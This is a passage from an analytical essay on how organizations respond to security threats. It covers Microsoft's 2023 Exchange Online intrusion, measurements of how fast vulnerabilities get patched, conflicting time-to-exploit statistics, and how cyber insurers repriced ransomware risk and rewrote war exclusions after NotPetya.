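In May 2023 intruders linked to China began reading email in Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted mail service. They reached the mailboxes of 22 organizations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, before the State Department noticed. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts that studied major incidents for the US government, reported on the case in 2024. The intruders had forged login credentials with a cryptographic key that Microsoft created in 2016. Microsoft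 stopped replacing such keys by hand in 2021, after the procedure contributed to an outage, and had not automated the task. A separate flaw allowed the intruders to use the key, which was meant for consumer accounts, to read government departments' mail.

The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It recalled Gates's memo and suggested that Microsoft consider putting security ahead of feature work on its cloud services again. It also noted evidence connecting the intruders to the group that had attacked Google in 2009.

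The four conditions cannot be enough on their own, because Microsoft still met them in 2023. It had a single chief executive, control of its software and far more money than in 2002, and in 2021 Chinese attackers had exploited flaws in its Exchange mail server on tens of thousands of machines. One reason may be that Microsoft designed its 2002 reforms to find mistakes in code before a product shipped, while the stolen key, which should have been retired but was still valid, exposed a weakness in how it ran a service. Microsoft's managers already knew the difference. Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of its cloud business, wrote in the 2022 anniversary collection that the company's responsibility now included operating software securely.

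The decision to stop replacing keys also shows how a company can drift from a priority it has already set. Gates had asked for services that were both secure and always available, and in 2021 the two goals conflicted. Staff had just been through an outage, which gave them a reason to favor availability. In May 2024 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told employees to choose security when it conflicted with another priority, much as Gates had 22 years earlier.

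Yahoo's encrypted links protected data from someone tapping the fiber, but not from an intruder who got into the database. Thieves had already stolen data on all three billion Yahoo accounts in August 2013, although the company did not know it. Late in 2014, months after Stamos announced the encryption, other intruders took data on more than 500 million accounts. The US Securities and Exchange Commission later found that Yahoo's security team had learned of the second theft within days, but the company did not tell the public until September 2016. Mayer had been able to order encryption in 19 days, so the lack of a decision-maker does not explain the delay.

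### Why companies' own accounts favor success

The 2009 attacks hit more than twenty companies, and Google's response is by far the best documented. Walker says the other companies either hadn't discovered the attacks or hadn't wanted to disclose them. In *9 Years After*, Andy Ellis, formerly Akamai's security chief, describes a similar change there that he says took nine years. Firms that abandoned such a project have little reason to write about it, so the published cases probably make success look more common, and perhaps quicker, than it is.

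The people who describe these projects usually ran them. Lipner and Howard led the work they assess and acknowledge that part of their paper rests on their own team's opinions. Google also had a commercial interest in BeyondCorp, because it had begun offering parts of the system to customers three months before Saltonstall's article recommended it. None of this makes the accounts false, and Walker was frank about Google's mistakes, but he described them 12 years later, when Google could present the solution alongside them.

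Microsoft published its anniversary collection in January 2022, after it had stopped replacing the keys and 16 months before the Exchange Online intrusion began. One contributor wrote that the world was far more secure than it had been 20 years earlier. James Forshaw, a security researcher from outside the company, gave the most cautious assessment. He thought exploitable flaws had become harder to find but that there were now more places to look for them.

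## Measurements of how fast organizations patch

Researchers can measure patching without relying on what companies such as Google, Yahoo and Microsoft chose to publish about their own defenses, because an unpatched computer often answers a network request differently from a patched one. These measurements cover thousands of unaudited organizations and are mostly of implementation lag.

### Scanners and survival curves

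Some scanners work from outside an organization's network. Shodan, a search engine for Internet-connected devices, contacts public addresses across the Internet, records the responses and, for some flaws, can detect whether a machine is vulnerable. It can't reach machines behind a company's firewall. Scanners that companies run inside their own networks find far more machines, and scanner vendors compile statistics from their customers' results. Those statistics leave out organizations that don't scan, which are probably slower to patch.

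Either type of data is enough to draw a survival curve. Suppose a company finds a flaw on ten servers. It patches nine of them, on days 2, 3, 5, 7, 9, 14, 20, 30 and 43. It never patches the tenth, because nobody knows who is responsible for it.

| Day | Servers patched so far | Share still unpatched |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 7 | 4 | 60% |
| 9 | 5 | 50% |
| 28 | 7 | 30% |
| 43 | 9 | 10% |
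| 365 | 9 | 10% |

The half-life, or the time it takes to patch half the servers, is 9 days. The average for the nine patched servers is about 15 days, which excludes the tenth. Over the first year, the ten servers spend a total of 498 days unpatched, and the tenth, which stays unpatched all year, accounts for 73% of that total.

Leaving unpatched machines out of the average can also make worse performance look better. If the company had never patched its two slowest servers either, the average for the patched ones would fall from 15 days to 9. For this reason, Empirical Security's *Remediation Half‑Life* recommends the half-life over the industry's usual average. It reports a half-life of 159 days across more than 500 firms and 3 billion findings, which cover vulnerabilities of every kind, including many that no attacker has used.

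*The Broken Physics of Remediation*, a report from Qualys, adds up unpatched days in the same way for Follina, a 2022 flaw in a Microsoft diagnostic tool that attackers could trigger with a Word document. Qualys sells vulnerability scanners and patching software. Its average affected customer had about 400 vulnerable machines, which together spent about 33,000 days exposed. Around 36% of that exposure came in the 30 days before disclosure, when attackers were already using the flaw and no patch existed. Another 19% came in the next 23 days, by the end of which customers had patched more than half of their machines. The remaining 44% came from machines they patched later or not at all.

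### EternalBlue after WannaCry

WannaCry gave administrators a strong reason to patch the flaw that EternalBlue exploits. A month after the attack, and three months after Microsoft released its patch, 91,081 services on the public Internet were still vulnerable, according to Shodan's *Analyzing Post-WannaCry SMB Exposure*.

Much larger numbers have also circulated, but most of them count something other than vulnerable machines. EternalBlue attacked the first version of SMB, the protocol that Windows uses to share files. Of the 2.3 million SMB services that Shodan found on the Internet, 96% still supported that version but only 4% were vulnerable, because Microsoft's patch repaired the old protocol without removing it. At least 38% had never had the flaw because they ran Samba, a separate program that offers the same type of file sharing. Half of the Samba services that allowed anonymous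 access were on the network of a single provider, Etisalat.

Even counts of the same thing vary. The security company Rapid7 (2017) found just over 1 million devices offering SMB four days after WannaCry. Shodan's total a month later was more than twice that. Rapid7 (2019) warned that results depend on how and where one scans and what one is trying to count.

The confusion was greatest on WannaCry's second anniversary. *Two years after WannaCry, a million computers remain at risk* (Dissent, 2019) relayed a news report that up to 1.7 million machines were still vulnerable, or about a million according to Shodan's data. Verdict also cited a Shodan figure of almost a million, but as the number of machines still using the old protocol. If both stories drew on the same data, which seems likely, the million was not a count of unpatched machines. Otherwise, the number of vulnerable machines would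 have risen more than tenfold in the two years after a famous attack.

*EternalBlue 5 years after WannaCry and NotPetya* (Kopriva, 2022), a SANS Institute diary entry, reported that by July 2022 Shodan's data showed 5,565 machines vulnerable to EternalBlue. The largest numbers were in Russia (742) and Taiwan (735). Some of the machines counted were honeypots, decoys that imitate vulnerable machines to study attackers, but Kopriva thought honeypots made up well under half of the total. This seems to be the most recent published count.

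The total had therefore fallen by 94% in about five years, equivalent to halving every 15 months. Some of the decline came from owners scrapping old computers or moving them behind firewalls rather than patching them. The number of vulnerable machines inside private networks, where WannaCry did most of its damage in the NHS, was never public. Paganini (2017) reported in *Eternal Blues scanner allowed to find 50,000 EternalBlue-vulnerable host* that a free tool administrators ran on their own networks found more than 50,000 vulnerable computers in two weeks. That is more than half of Shodan's total for the whole Internet, even though it includes only networks where someone chose to run the tool.

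### Patching of flaws already under attack

EternalBlue is a single, unusually famous flaw. CISA's KEV catalog lets researchers track the patching of many flaws, counting from the day CISA lists each one as exploited.

Verizon, the telecommunications company, uses the catalog in its yearly *Data Breach Investigations Report*. The May 2026 edition found that more than 13,000 organizations had fully fixed only 26% of the KEV flaws on their systems, down from 38% the year before, according to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year*. The median time to fully patch a flaw rose from 32 days to 43. Attackers got in by exploiting vulnerabilities in 31% of the breaches, up from 20%. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* notes that exploits overtook stolen credentials for the first time in the report's 19-year history, and that the data end in October 2025, before the surge in AI-assisted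 vulnerability research.

Qualys, one of the companies that supplied Verizon's patching data, later published more of its own figures. It counts instances, where one instance is one flaw on one machine. The table gives the share of KEV instances still open after CISA listed the flaw.

| Year | Instances | Open at day 7 | Open at day 28 | Open at day 91 | Open at day 364 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
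| 2022 | 68.7 million | 61.5% | 44.6% | 32.4% | 18.0% |
| 2023 | 120.8 million | 70.7% | 34.8% | 19.4% | 7.3% |
| 2024 | 295.8 million | 60.0% | 27.0% | 14.6% | 5.1% |
| 2025 | 527.3 million | 68.1% | 35.0% | 20.6% | 9.0% |

Customers' patching improved for two years, then fell back in 2025 to roughly its 2023 level. The number of vulnerability instances still open at day 28 rose from 31 million in 2022 to 184 million in 2025 because there were so many more instances overall.

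Small differences between years deserve some caution. Qualys acknowledges that it had less than a year to observe flaws that CISA listed late in each period, which makes the last column look somewhat better than it should. These figures come from the report's appendix. The main part, which Qualys wrote two months earlier, gives the share open at day 7 in 2025 as 63%, five points lower. Both parts show the share rising over time.

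### Why 9 days and 43 days are both right

Qualys also reports that in both 2024 and 2025, its customers took a median of 9 days to close an instance after detecting it. Verizon's figure is 43 days, but the two companies measure different things.

The ten-server example produces both figures. Qualys measures the median patched server, which took 9 days. Verizon counts a flaw as fully patched only when an organization has fixed it everywhere. If the company had owned only the first nine servers, it would have finished on day 43. The tenth server is never patched, so the flaw lowers Verizon's other figure, the share of flaws that organizations fully fixed, which was 26%.

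Qualys's 9 days covers only instances that customers eventually closed. Verizon's 43 days presumably covers only flaws that organizations finished patching, because with 74% of flaws unfinished, the whole group would have no median. Neither figure shows how long the worst cases stay open. Qualys's average time to close fell from 32.0 days in 2024 to 23.6 in 2025, but the share of instances still open rose from 3.6% to 8.9%. Some of the improvement in the average may come from leaving out slow cases that were still open.

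The remaining gap between the companies' figures is also smaller than it looks. Qualys's customers closed 91% of their KEV instances in 2025, while Verizon's organizations fully fixed 26% of their flaws. If a flaw is on 14 machines and each has an independent 91% chance of being patched, the chance that all 14 are patched is about 27%. This is only a rough guide because failures tend to cluster on particular machines, but it shows how an organization can patch most of its machines and still leave most flaws open somewhere.

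### Whether patching has reached a limit

Verizon and Qualys both argue that organizations can't patch much faster than they do now. IT Brew's *By the numbers* quotes Alex Pinto, the lead author of Verizon's report, as saying, "We have reached the speed of light." According to Verizon, organizations fix at most 30% to 40% of KEV instances in the first week after detection. In Qualys's *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, Abbasi writes that staff worked as fast as before but their load grew nearly eightfold in four years.

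Between 58% and 64% of instances were still open seven days after detection in every year from 2022 to 2025. If the limit were how much work staff can do, that share should have risen sharply as the load grew, but customers increased the number of instances they closed from 61 million in 2022 to 480 million in 2025. Growth in the load also fits the yearly results poorly. The load rose by 145% in 2024, when customers patched faster than in any other year, and by only 78% in 2025, when they slowed down.

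The number of instances closed is also a poor measure of work. A company that sends one update to 10,000 laptops closes 10,000 instances, perhaps with less effort than restarting one critical server takes. In Qualys's closer study of 52 KEV flaws, the median time to close a flaw on laptops and other user devices was consistently under 14 days, even when a single flaw had more than 12 million instances. The median for one flaw in Cisco network equipment was 232 days. Qualys attributes such delays to downtime, manual updates and the limited periods in which companies allow changes to important systems. NHS trusts that feared interrupting clinics and plant operators who could not stop their turbines faced similar constraints. How fast organizations patch such systems seems to depend on when they are willing to interrupt them, so more staff would help only where they make interruptions shorter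 or less risky.

Part of the setback in 2025 may also come from starting the count at the CISA listing date. By the end of the day on which CISA listed a flaw, customers had already closed about 20% of its instances in 2024 but only 14% in 2025. That difference accounts for more than five of the eight points by which the day-7 figure worsened. A possible reason is that CISA is listing flaws sooner. Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026) reports that the median time between a serious flaw's publication and its listing in the KEV catalog fell from 8.5 days to 5.0. With earlier listing, a company that patches at its usual speed will have more machines open on the day of listing. Measured from detection, the share open at day 7 rose by only two points. If CISA was listing flaws sooner because attackers were using them sooner, customers would still be in more danger,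 but their own patching would have slowed very little.

Qualys treats closures made before CISA listed a flaw as deliberate action by customers who anticipated the threat. Some probably were, but a company that automatically installs every monthly update would also close many instances before the listing, without knowing anything about attackers.

Qualys sells software that checks whether a flaw is exploitable and automates the response, and its report concludes that only such automation can close the gap. This commercial interest doesn't make its records unreliable, but it is a reason to check its explanation separately from its data. Pinto instead recommended limiting what attackers can reach, for example by dividing up networks. Tenable, which also supplied data to Verizon, sells products for managing vulnerabilities too. In its *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026), the average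 share of assets left unfixed was above 50% in nearly every product category, with the highest share in software development tools.

### Conflicting figures for time to exploit

Published figures for time to exploit differ even more than those for patching. Illumio's *The Race to Stop AI From Turning Vulnerabilities Into Breaches* gives a median of about ten months in 2021 and three hours in 2026. Flashpoint's *N-Day Vulnerability Trends* reports that the average fell from 745 days in 2020 to 44 days in 2025. Illumio sells tools for containing intruders, and Flashpoint sells intelligence about vulnerabilities.

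Illumio's numbers come from the Zero Day Clock, a project that computes time to exploit from public data. The ten months is the 2021 average of 304 days in the yearly table in Zero Day Clock's *Methodology*, calculated after removing the most extreme 10% of cases. The median that year was 68 days. The three hours is the average at one point in time, and that average keeps changing. It was 2.4 days on May 11, 2026, based on only 44 flaws. It was −8 hours by July 23, according to IT Brief UK, and Gerlach (2026) reported −23 hours in August in *Time to Exploit Went Negative. Your Code Was Never On the Clock*. A negative figure means that, on average, attacks came before disclosure.

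Other companies end their measurements at different events. Tenable's *Cyber risk lurks in the vulnerability disclosure gaps* measures the time until someone publishes working exploit code, which may happen long before or after an attack. Google's *M-Trends 2026* reports an average of about −7 days, and CERT-EU's *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now* repeats that figure. Google measures from the release of the patch, according to Atkinson's *Security Stagflation*.

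| Source | Clock starts | Clock stops | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero Day Clock | Entry in the US government's vulnerability database | Earliest date in lists of exploited flaws, with exploit-code dates for some older flaws | Average of 304 days for 2021 flaws and 2.4 days for 2026 flaws, as of May 2026 |
| Flashpoint | Public disclosure | First observed exploitation | Average of 745 days in 2020 and 44 in 2025 |
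| Google | Release of the patch | First exploitation | Average of −1 day in 2024 and −7 in 2025 |
| Rapid7 | Publication | CISA's listing in the KEV catalog | Average of 61.0 days, falling to 28.5 in 2025 |
| Tenable | Publication | Release of working exploit code | Average of about 21 days, median of 3 |

The long-run declines are partly an artifact of record-keeping. The Zero Day Clock uses the date on which CISA listed a flaw as a date of exploitation, but CISA's catalog began only in November 2021. If a flaw was disclosed in June 2018 and attackers used it a month later, but no other source recorded the attack, the Clock could show a delay of more than three years. To reduce this problem, the project uses the publication dates of exploit code for some older flaws, but publication doesn't show that anyone used the code in an attack. On another page, the project defines its measure as the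 time to the first working exploit.

jericho.blog's *Zero Day Clock* (2026) makes several of these criticisms and adds that the government database often records a flaw later than its real disclosure. Suppose a researcher describes a flaw on Monday, attackers use it on Wednesday and the database lists it on Friday. The Clock would then count it as a zero-day. For 2024 the Clock had 320 zero-days, while the database that the blog's author works on had 89. That database belongs to Flashpoint, so the author is criticizing a free alternative to a product that his or her employer sells, but the objection about dates holds regardless.

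Recent flaws have also had less time for late attacks to occur. The median time to exploit for 2018 flaws is 771 days, but by May 2026 no flaw from 2025 had been public for more than 16 months, so none could have a time to exploit that long. Flashpoint's averages have the same problem. If the data include zero-days, this bias can even make the average negative. Gerlach acknowledges the bias but argues that it can only pull the average toward zero. For example, suppose attackers exploit three flaws 20 days before disclosure, 4 days before and 90 days after. The true average is 22 days, but one month after disclosure only the first two attacks have happened, and the average is −12 days.

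The number of flaws that attackers used on or before the day of disclosure is a better guide to the trend, because later attacks can't add to it. Based on the Clock's table, this number rose from about 150 for 2022 flaws to about 300 for 2024, then fell to about 260 for 2025. These totals include any false zero-days, but they suggest that early exploitation has roughly doubled. That is a large change, but much smaller than a fall from ten months to three hours.

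Gerlach cites a Google analysis of flaws that attackers exploited after disclosure. Attackers used 12% of them within a day of the patch, 29% within a week and 56% within a month. A company that met a 30-day deadline by always patching on the last day would therefore still be vulnerable when attackers began exploiting more than half of these flaws.

These figures measure the first known attack on anyone, which is rarely the first attack on a particular organization. If the NSA's reported use of EternalBlue counts, its time to exploit was negative by several years, yet English hospitals still had weeks to install the patch. Follina similarly spread to state-backed groups first and ransomware gangs later. In its sample of 52 KEV flaws, Qualys found that attackers had used half before disclosure, and that for 88% of the flaws, organizations took longer on average to patch than attackers took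 to exploit them. Qualys chose flaws with complete records, which tend to be prominent. Even in this sample, defenders sometimes had time to patch before the first attack. Attackers first used one flaw in Oracle's WebLogic server software 71 days after disclosure, but organizations took an average of 242 days to patch it.

### Flaws that attackers never use

Attackers never use most vulnerabilities, so slow patching may be a sensible way to save effort. Of the 48,172 vulnerabilities disclosed in 2025, Qualys counts 357, or 0.74%, that were remotely exploitable, had working exploit code, and were being actively used by attackers. The Zero Day Clock, which has a looser definition, puts the exploited share at about 1.5%. These figures seriously weaken the case against the firms in Empirical Security's data for taking 159 days to fix half of their flaws. Many of those flaws could probably wait,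 for much the same reason that Gordon and colleagues' company could wait to hire its consultants.

The objection is weaker against the Verizon and Qualys figures, because attackers had used every flaw in the KEV catalog against someone. Even then, an open instance isn't always dangerous, since a firewall may block the attack or the vulnerable feature may be switched off. Some of the 35% of instances still open at day 28 in 2025 were therefore safe, but Qualys's curve doesn't show how many.

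The small number of exploited flaws also counts against the idea that organizations have too much to patch. Verizon's median organization had 16 KEV flaws to fix in 2025, or about one every three weeks, up from 11. Atkinson, the security chief at the Center for Internet Security, cites a similar finding from FIRST, an international association of security response teams. FIRST expects about 66,000 disclosures in 2026, but only about 7% of the year's flaws are in the KEV catalog or have an estimated chance of exploitation above 10%. The number that organizations need to patch urgently has stayed nearly flat. Atkinson largely accepts this but argues that the scarce resource is the ability to tell which flaws matter. Seven percent of 66,000 is about 4,600 flaws, roughly 13 times the number that Qualys found attackers using in 2025. Organizations that patch everything in that 7% will still spend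 most of their effort on flaws that nobody attacks.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company faces 1,000 new flaws a year, attackers will use ten of them, and each emergency patch costs $1,000. Rushing every patch costs $1 million, while rushing only the 7% that a filter marks as urgent costs $70,000. If the filter catches eight of the ten, the other $930,000 would protect against only two flaws, which is worthwhile only if the expected loss from each is more than $465,000. But such filters are based on past attacks. If attackers began using flaws that the filter ranks low, and it missed ten a year instead of two, the break-even loss would fall to $93,000 per flaw.

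## Ransomware and the price of cyber insurance

Cyber insurers have to estimate how likely an attack is, and they lose money if they guess too low. Their premiums and policy terms therefore amount to a threat model expressed partly in prices, and because most policies last a year, each revision can be dated. A scan can show that a company left a flaw open, but not how likely the company thought an attack was.

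### How ransomware became a business

The first known ransomware, in 1989, displayed a demand that victims mail payment to a post office box in Panama. Collecting money this way was slow and easy to trace. CryptoLocker, which began spreading in September 2013, accepted Bitcoin, and its success showed other criminals that they could collect from victims in any country without going through a bank that might freeze or reverse the payment.

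Developers then began renting out their tools, an arrangement known as ransomware-as-a-service. The developers maintain the software, and affiliates carry out the attacks and give the developers a share of each ransom. One person no longer needed the skills both to write reliable ransomware and to break into a company. The *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2025) from NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators, describes one such service, RansomHub, whose affiliates took data from hundreds of organizations in health care, finance and manufacturing. It also cites a count of 33 new or rebranded groups in 2024.

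Until late 2019, a company with good backups could often refuse to pay a ransom because it could restore the locked files itself. That November a gang called Maze published files it had stolen from a victim that would not pay, and other gangs copied the method. Backups can't stop a gang from publishing files it has stolen.

Small organizations had long assumed that they were not targets because they had little worth stealing. A data thief needs a buyer, and nobody would buy a dental practice's appointment book. A ransomware gang charges the practice to restore access to it, and the practice can't see patients without it. The gang cares about how much the victim needs its files, and almost every organization needs some of them badly.

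Insurance purchases suggest that this assumption faded slowly. According to *Cyber Insurance* (2021), a US Government Accountability Office report to Congress, the share of the broker Marsh McLennan's clients who bought cyber insurance rose from 26% in 2016 to 47% in 2020. Education and health care, which hold a great deal of personal data, had among the highest rates. Smaller firms lagged behind larger ones, partly because they underestimated the risk. In a 2017 survey, 87% of small businesses said they felt vulnerable to cyberattacks, but they could say so without spending anything on protection. In another survey, more than 60% of brokers said the main reasons for new sales were that clients had suffered an attack or heard of someone else's losses.

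### What a premium assumes

Suppose an insurer expects 2% of its clients to make a claim each year, at an average cost of $150,000. Its expected cost is then $3,000 per policy. The insurer also has to pay staff and brokers, and it wants a profit, so it aims to spend only 60% of its premiums on claims. It therefore charges $3,000 / 0.6 = $5,000, which is within the range that brokers gave GAO for a mid-size company buying $1 million of cover.

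The share of premiums that goes to claims is the loss ratio:

Loss ratio = claims and the cost of defending them / premiums

If ransomware raises the share of clients with a claim to 3% and the average claim to $200,000, the expected cost doubles to $6,000 per policy. The loss ratio becomes 120%, and the insurer loses money even before paying its staff. To return to 60%, it could double the premium to $10,000. It could also cap what it pays for ransomware, or accept only clients with a safeguard that prevents a third of claims, which would lower the expected cost to $4,000 and the required premium to about $6,670. Insurers did all of these things in 2020 and 2021.

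Researchers can also use insurance prices to infer what insurers believe about cyber losses. In *The County Fair Cyber Loss Distribution*, Daniel Woods, Tyler Moore and Andrew Simpson collected 6,828 prices from documents that 26 insurers had filed with American regulators, then estimated the distribution of losses that would best explain them. For a hypothetical retailer with $50 million in annual revenue, the prices implied a 2.3% chance each year of a liability loss between $100,000 and $10 million. Most organizations never write down a threat model this precise, though the estimate may be wrong.

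Insurers had poor data to work with. A second report, GAO's *Cyber Insurance* (2022), shows how much official figures differed. Victims reported 3,729 ransomware incidents to the FBI in 2021, with losses of $49 million, or about $13,000 each. That total excludes lost business, and some victims reported no loss figure. Financial institutions reported $590 million in suspicious activity related to ransomware in the first half of 2021, 12 times the FBI's figure for the entire year.

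### Prices, limits and required controls

Claims used up a growing share of premiums for several years before prices rose. GAO (2021) reported that the loss ratio on stand-alone cyber policies rose from 16% in 2016 to 33% in 2019, while premiums stayed fairly steady in 2017 and 2018. Insurance Journal (2021) reported a separate series for the 20 largest insurance groups, in which the average loss ratio rose from 44.6% in 2019 to 66.9% in 2020 and at least one group paid out more than it collected.

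More than half of brokers reported that cyber insurance premiums rose 10% to 30% between the third and fourth quarters of 2020. In the second quarter of 2021, according to GAO, insurers cut the maximum payout under a policy from $10 million to about $5 million. By the end of 2021, rates were rising by more than 34% in a single quarter, and ransomware was involved in 75% of claims. Insurers also added lower limits for ransomware and made clients pay a share of each ransomware claim.

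NAIC figures for US-based insurers show how much of the growth came from price. The last row uses the 2025 totals from *Cyber Insurance Losses Rise As Prices Keep Falling, NAIC Report Shows* (Hinton, 2026).

| Year | Premiums | Policies in force | Average premium per policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $2.75 billion | 4.02 million | $690 |
| 2021 | $4.83 billion | 3.75 million | $1,290 |
| 2022 | $7.26 billion | 3.91 million | $1,860 |
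| 2023 | $7.25 billion | 4.37 million | $1,660 |
| 2024 | $7.08 billion | 4.37 million | $1,620 |
| 2025 | $7.46 billion | 5.84 million | $1,280 |

In 2021 insurers collected 75% more in premiums from 7% fewer policies. The average premium per policy is low because it combines large corporate policies with cheap add-ons to other insurance, which made up 55% of policies but only 4% of premiums in 2024. The fall in the average in 2025 may therefore partly reflect an increase in add-ons.

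Insurers also became stricter about whom they would cover. The best-known new requirement was multi-factor login, in which users give a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. In July 2022 the insurer Travelers asked a federal court in Illinois to cancel the policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer. After a ransomware attack, Travelers found that the company used multi-factor login only for its firewall, although its insurance application said that it protected other systems too. The company agreed to the cancellation within two months. Its threat model had become a statement that its insurer could check after an attack, and the company could lose its cover if the statement was false.

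How long insurers took to respond depends on when the jump in attacker capability began. If it began when Maze published its victim's files in November 2019, insurers were raising prices sharply within about a year and had cut coverage limits within 19 months. If it began in 2016, when the loss ratio started to climb, they took about four years to raise prices. But a loss ratio of 33% still leaves plenty of room for profit, so insurers lost little by waiting for most of those four years, much as a company can sensibly delay buying defenses while its losses are small. Once they acted, they needed about a year to apply a change to every client as policies came up for renewal.

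Higher prices were the main reason insurers' profits recovered. The broker Aon found that loss ratios returned to 2019 levels in 2022, according to ProgramBusiness' *US Cyber Loss Ratios Returned to 2019 Levels in 2022*. The average premium on a stand-alone policy rose by 45%, and claims became 12% less frequent. If the average claim had stayed the same size, the price increase alone would have cut the loss ratio by 31%, and the fall in claims alone would have cut it by 12%. Better security may explain some of the fall in claims, but Russia's invasion of Ukraine also disrupted criminal gangs in both countries that year.

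Profits then attracted competitors. Dyson (2026) reports for S&P Global that global prices have fallen since the third quarter of 2023 and that cuts for some large British companies had reached 19%. A broker at Marsh described the British market as "a bit of a bloodbath." In 2025 an attack stopped production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover for more than a month, but prices kept falling, partly because some of that year's most prominent victims had little or no cover, which left insurers with fewer claims to pay.

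American insurers' loss ratio rose to 53% in 2025, the highest since the pandemic-era surge in ransomware, while prices continued to fall. Claims rose 20%, but claim counts can mislead, because 74% of the claims that insurers closed in 2024 ended without a payment. *Global Commercial Insurance Rates Drop 5% in Q3; Signs of Stabilization* (Hemenway, 2026) reports that American cyber prices had stopped falling by the third quarter of 2026, while the global average fell another 4%.

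### NotPetya and the war exclusion

Insurers took much longer to revise their policy terms on attacks by states. In June 2017, six weeks after WannaCry, Russian military intelligence released NotPetya through Ukrainian tax software. It destroyed data on computers around the world and, by GAO's estimate, caused about $10 billion in damage. Merck, an American drug company, lost about 40,000 computers and put its losses at $1.4 billion. The snack maker Mondelez lost 1,700 servers and 24,000 laptops and claimed more than $100 million.

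Both companies claimed under property policies that covered damage to data and software. Such policies usually exclude losses from war, because war can harm so many clients at once that no insurer could pay them all. Some insurers paid NotPetya claims, according to GAO, but others refused, citing war exclusions that nobody had previously applied to a cyberattack. The exclusions in these two cases covered "hostile or warlike action" by a government, in peace as well as war. In February 2018, the American and British governments blamed Russia's military for the attack, which supported the insurers' argument.

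Mondelez sued its insurer, Zurich, in Illinois in October 2018. They settled in October 2022, during the trial, so the court never ruled on the war exclusion. Merck had sued in New Jersey in August 2018. Its insurers argued that the attack was plainly hostile and that a government had carried it out. Merck replied that the exclusion applied to armed conflict, not to an attack on a drug company's computers. In December 2021 the trial judge agreed with Merck. The judge reasoned that insurers had known for years that states sometimes carried out cyberattacks but had not changed the wording, so Merck could reasonably expect the exclusion to cover only traditional warfare.

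A New Jersey appeals court upheld the decision in May 2023. Merck settled with the remaining insurers in January 2024, six and a half years after the attack and shortly before the state's highest court was due to hear the case. The rulings concerned one old policy wording in one state, but they made insurers bear the cost of the outdated threat model in their own policies.

In July 2019 Lloyd's of London, a marketplace where many insurers sell cover, told its insurers that their policies had to state clearly whether they covered cyber losses, starting with property policies in January 2020. The requirement addressed "silent cyber", the industry's term for cyber losses that a policy neither promises to cover nor excludes. In November 2021 the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers there, published model exclusions for cyber war.

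In August 2022 Lloyd's required stand-alone cyber policies to exclude losses from war and from state-backed attacks that seriously impair a state's security or ability to function. The policies also had to set out how the insurer and the client would decide which state was responsible, and make clear whether they covered computers outside the country under attack.

| Date | Event | Months since NotPetya |
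|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | NotPetya | 0 |
| February 2018 | American and British governments blame Russia | 8 |
| July 2019 | Lloyd's requires clear wording on cyber losses | 25 |
| November 2021 | Model exclusions for cyber war | 53 |
| August 2022 | Lloyd's requires exclusions for major state-backed attacks | 62 |
| March 2023 | The requirement takes effect for new and renewed policies | 69 |

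Insurers were already refusing claims by 2018, which shows they had accepted that their policies were exposed, so almost all of the delay was decision lag. The requirement also applied only at renewal, so a one-year policy sold just before it took effect could have kept the old wording until March 2024, nearly seven years after the attack.

Insurers can move much faster. After the September 11 attacks, which left no doubt about the size or cause of the damage, they generally stopped covering terrorism, and Congress created a federal program to share those losses within 14 months. After NotPetya, insurers without a large claim had less reason to rewrite their policies. Those with one were defending the old wording in court, and changing it would have made it easier for Merck and Mondelez to argue that the old wording was unclear.

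The new wording may not settle the next dispute either. NotPetya disrupted banks and government offices in Ukraine but did not impair the American state. Whether a policy would cover a company like Merck would therefore depend on how it treats computers outside the country under attack, and the model exclusions differed on this. Claims would also have to wait for evidence of who was responsible, and governments took eight months to announce who was behind NotPetya.

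### Whether insurers make their clients safer

Economists have long hoped that insurers could do for computer security what they did for fire safety. *The Evolution of Cyberinsurance*, a 2006 paper, predicted that insurers would develop security standards and charge lower premiums to clients that met them. An insurer sees claims from thousands of companies, so it may learn about a new type of attack long before most of them do. It can apply that lesson by requiring multi-factor login, even from clients that have never suffered an attack or read a security report. Fitch, a credit rating agency, told GAO that companies generally improve their security before applying for insurance to get a better price.

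Insurance can also weaken security, because a company that will recover most of its losses gains less from preventing them. Any cut in its security also affects the other companies connected to it. *Cyber Insurance for Cyber Resilience* (2023) summarizes earlier theoretical work in which insurance lowers the security of a whole network even as it reduces each client's own costs. The result depends on the assumptions. *On the Role of Risk Perceptions in Cyber Insurance Contracts* (2022) proves that insurance leads a client to spend more on protection under conditions that in effect require the insurer to judge the likely harm better than the client does.

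Insurers often know little about their clients. GAO cites a study by the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, which found that some small businesses answered as few as four questions to get cover, while large ones could face site visits and inspections of their equipment. In *Does Insurance Have a Future in Governing Cybersecurity?* (2020), Woods and Moore examined how insurers assess clients, prescribe controls and help after an attack, and identified market conditions that limit all three. Competition is an obvious one, because an insurer that demands expensive safeguards can lose customers to one that asks for less.

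Insurers may also learn less from attacks than their position suggests. Woods, Rainer Böhme, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Schwarcz interviewed 69 experts for *Lessons Lost* (2023), a study of what happens after insured companies suffer a breach. Insurers often appoint lawyers to direct the technical investigation. To keep evidence out of later lawsuits, the lawyers often tell investigators not to write formal reports or list the repairs a client needs, and they restrict access to whatever documents exist. This protects the client in court but can deprive the insurer and other companies of information they need to update their assumptions.

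The case for insurers was strongest in 2021 and 2022, when few insurers wanted new business and a company without multi-factor login could struggle to get cover. It is weaker when prices are falling. Dyson reports that insurers are broadening their cover to win customers, though an executive at AXA XL said the company still turned down clients when the price was too low. A convincing test would compare similar companies with and without insurance, before and after insurers introduced their requirements, and nobody seems to have published one.

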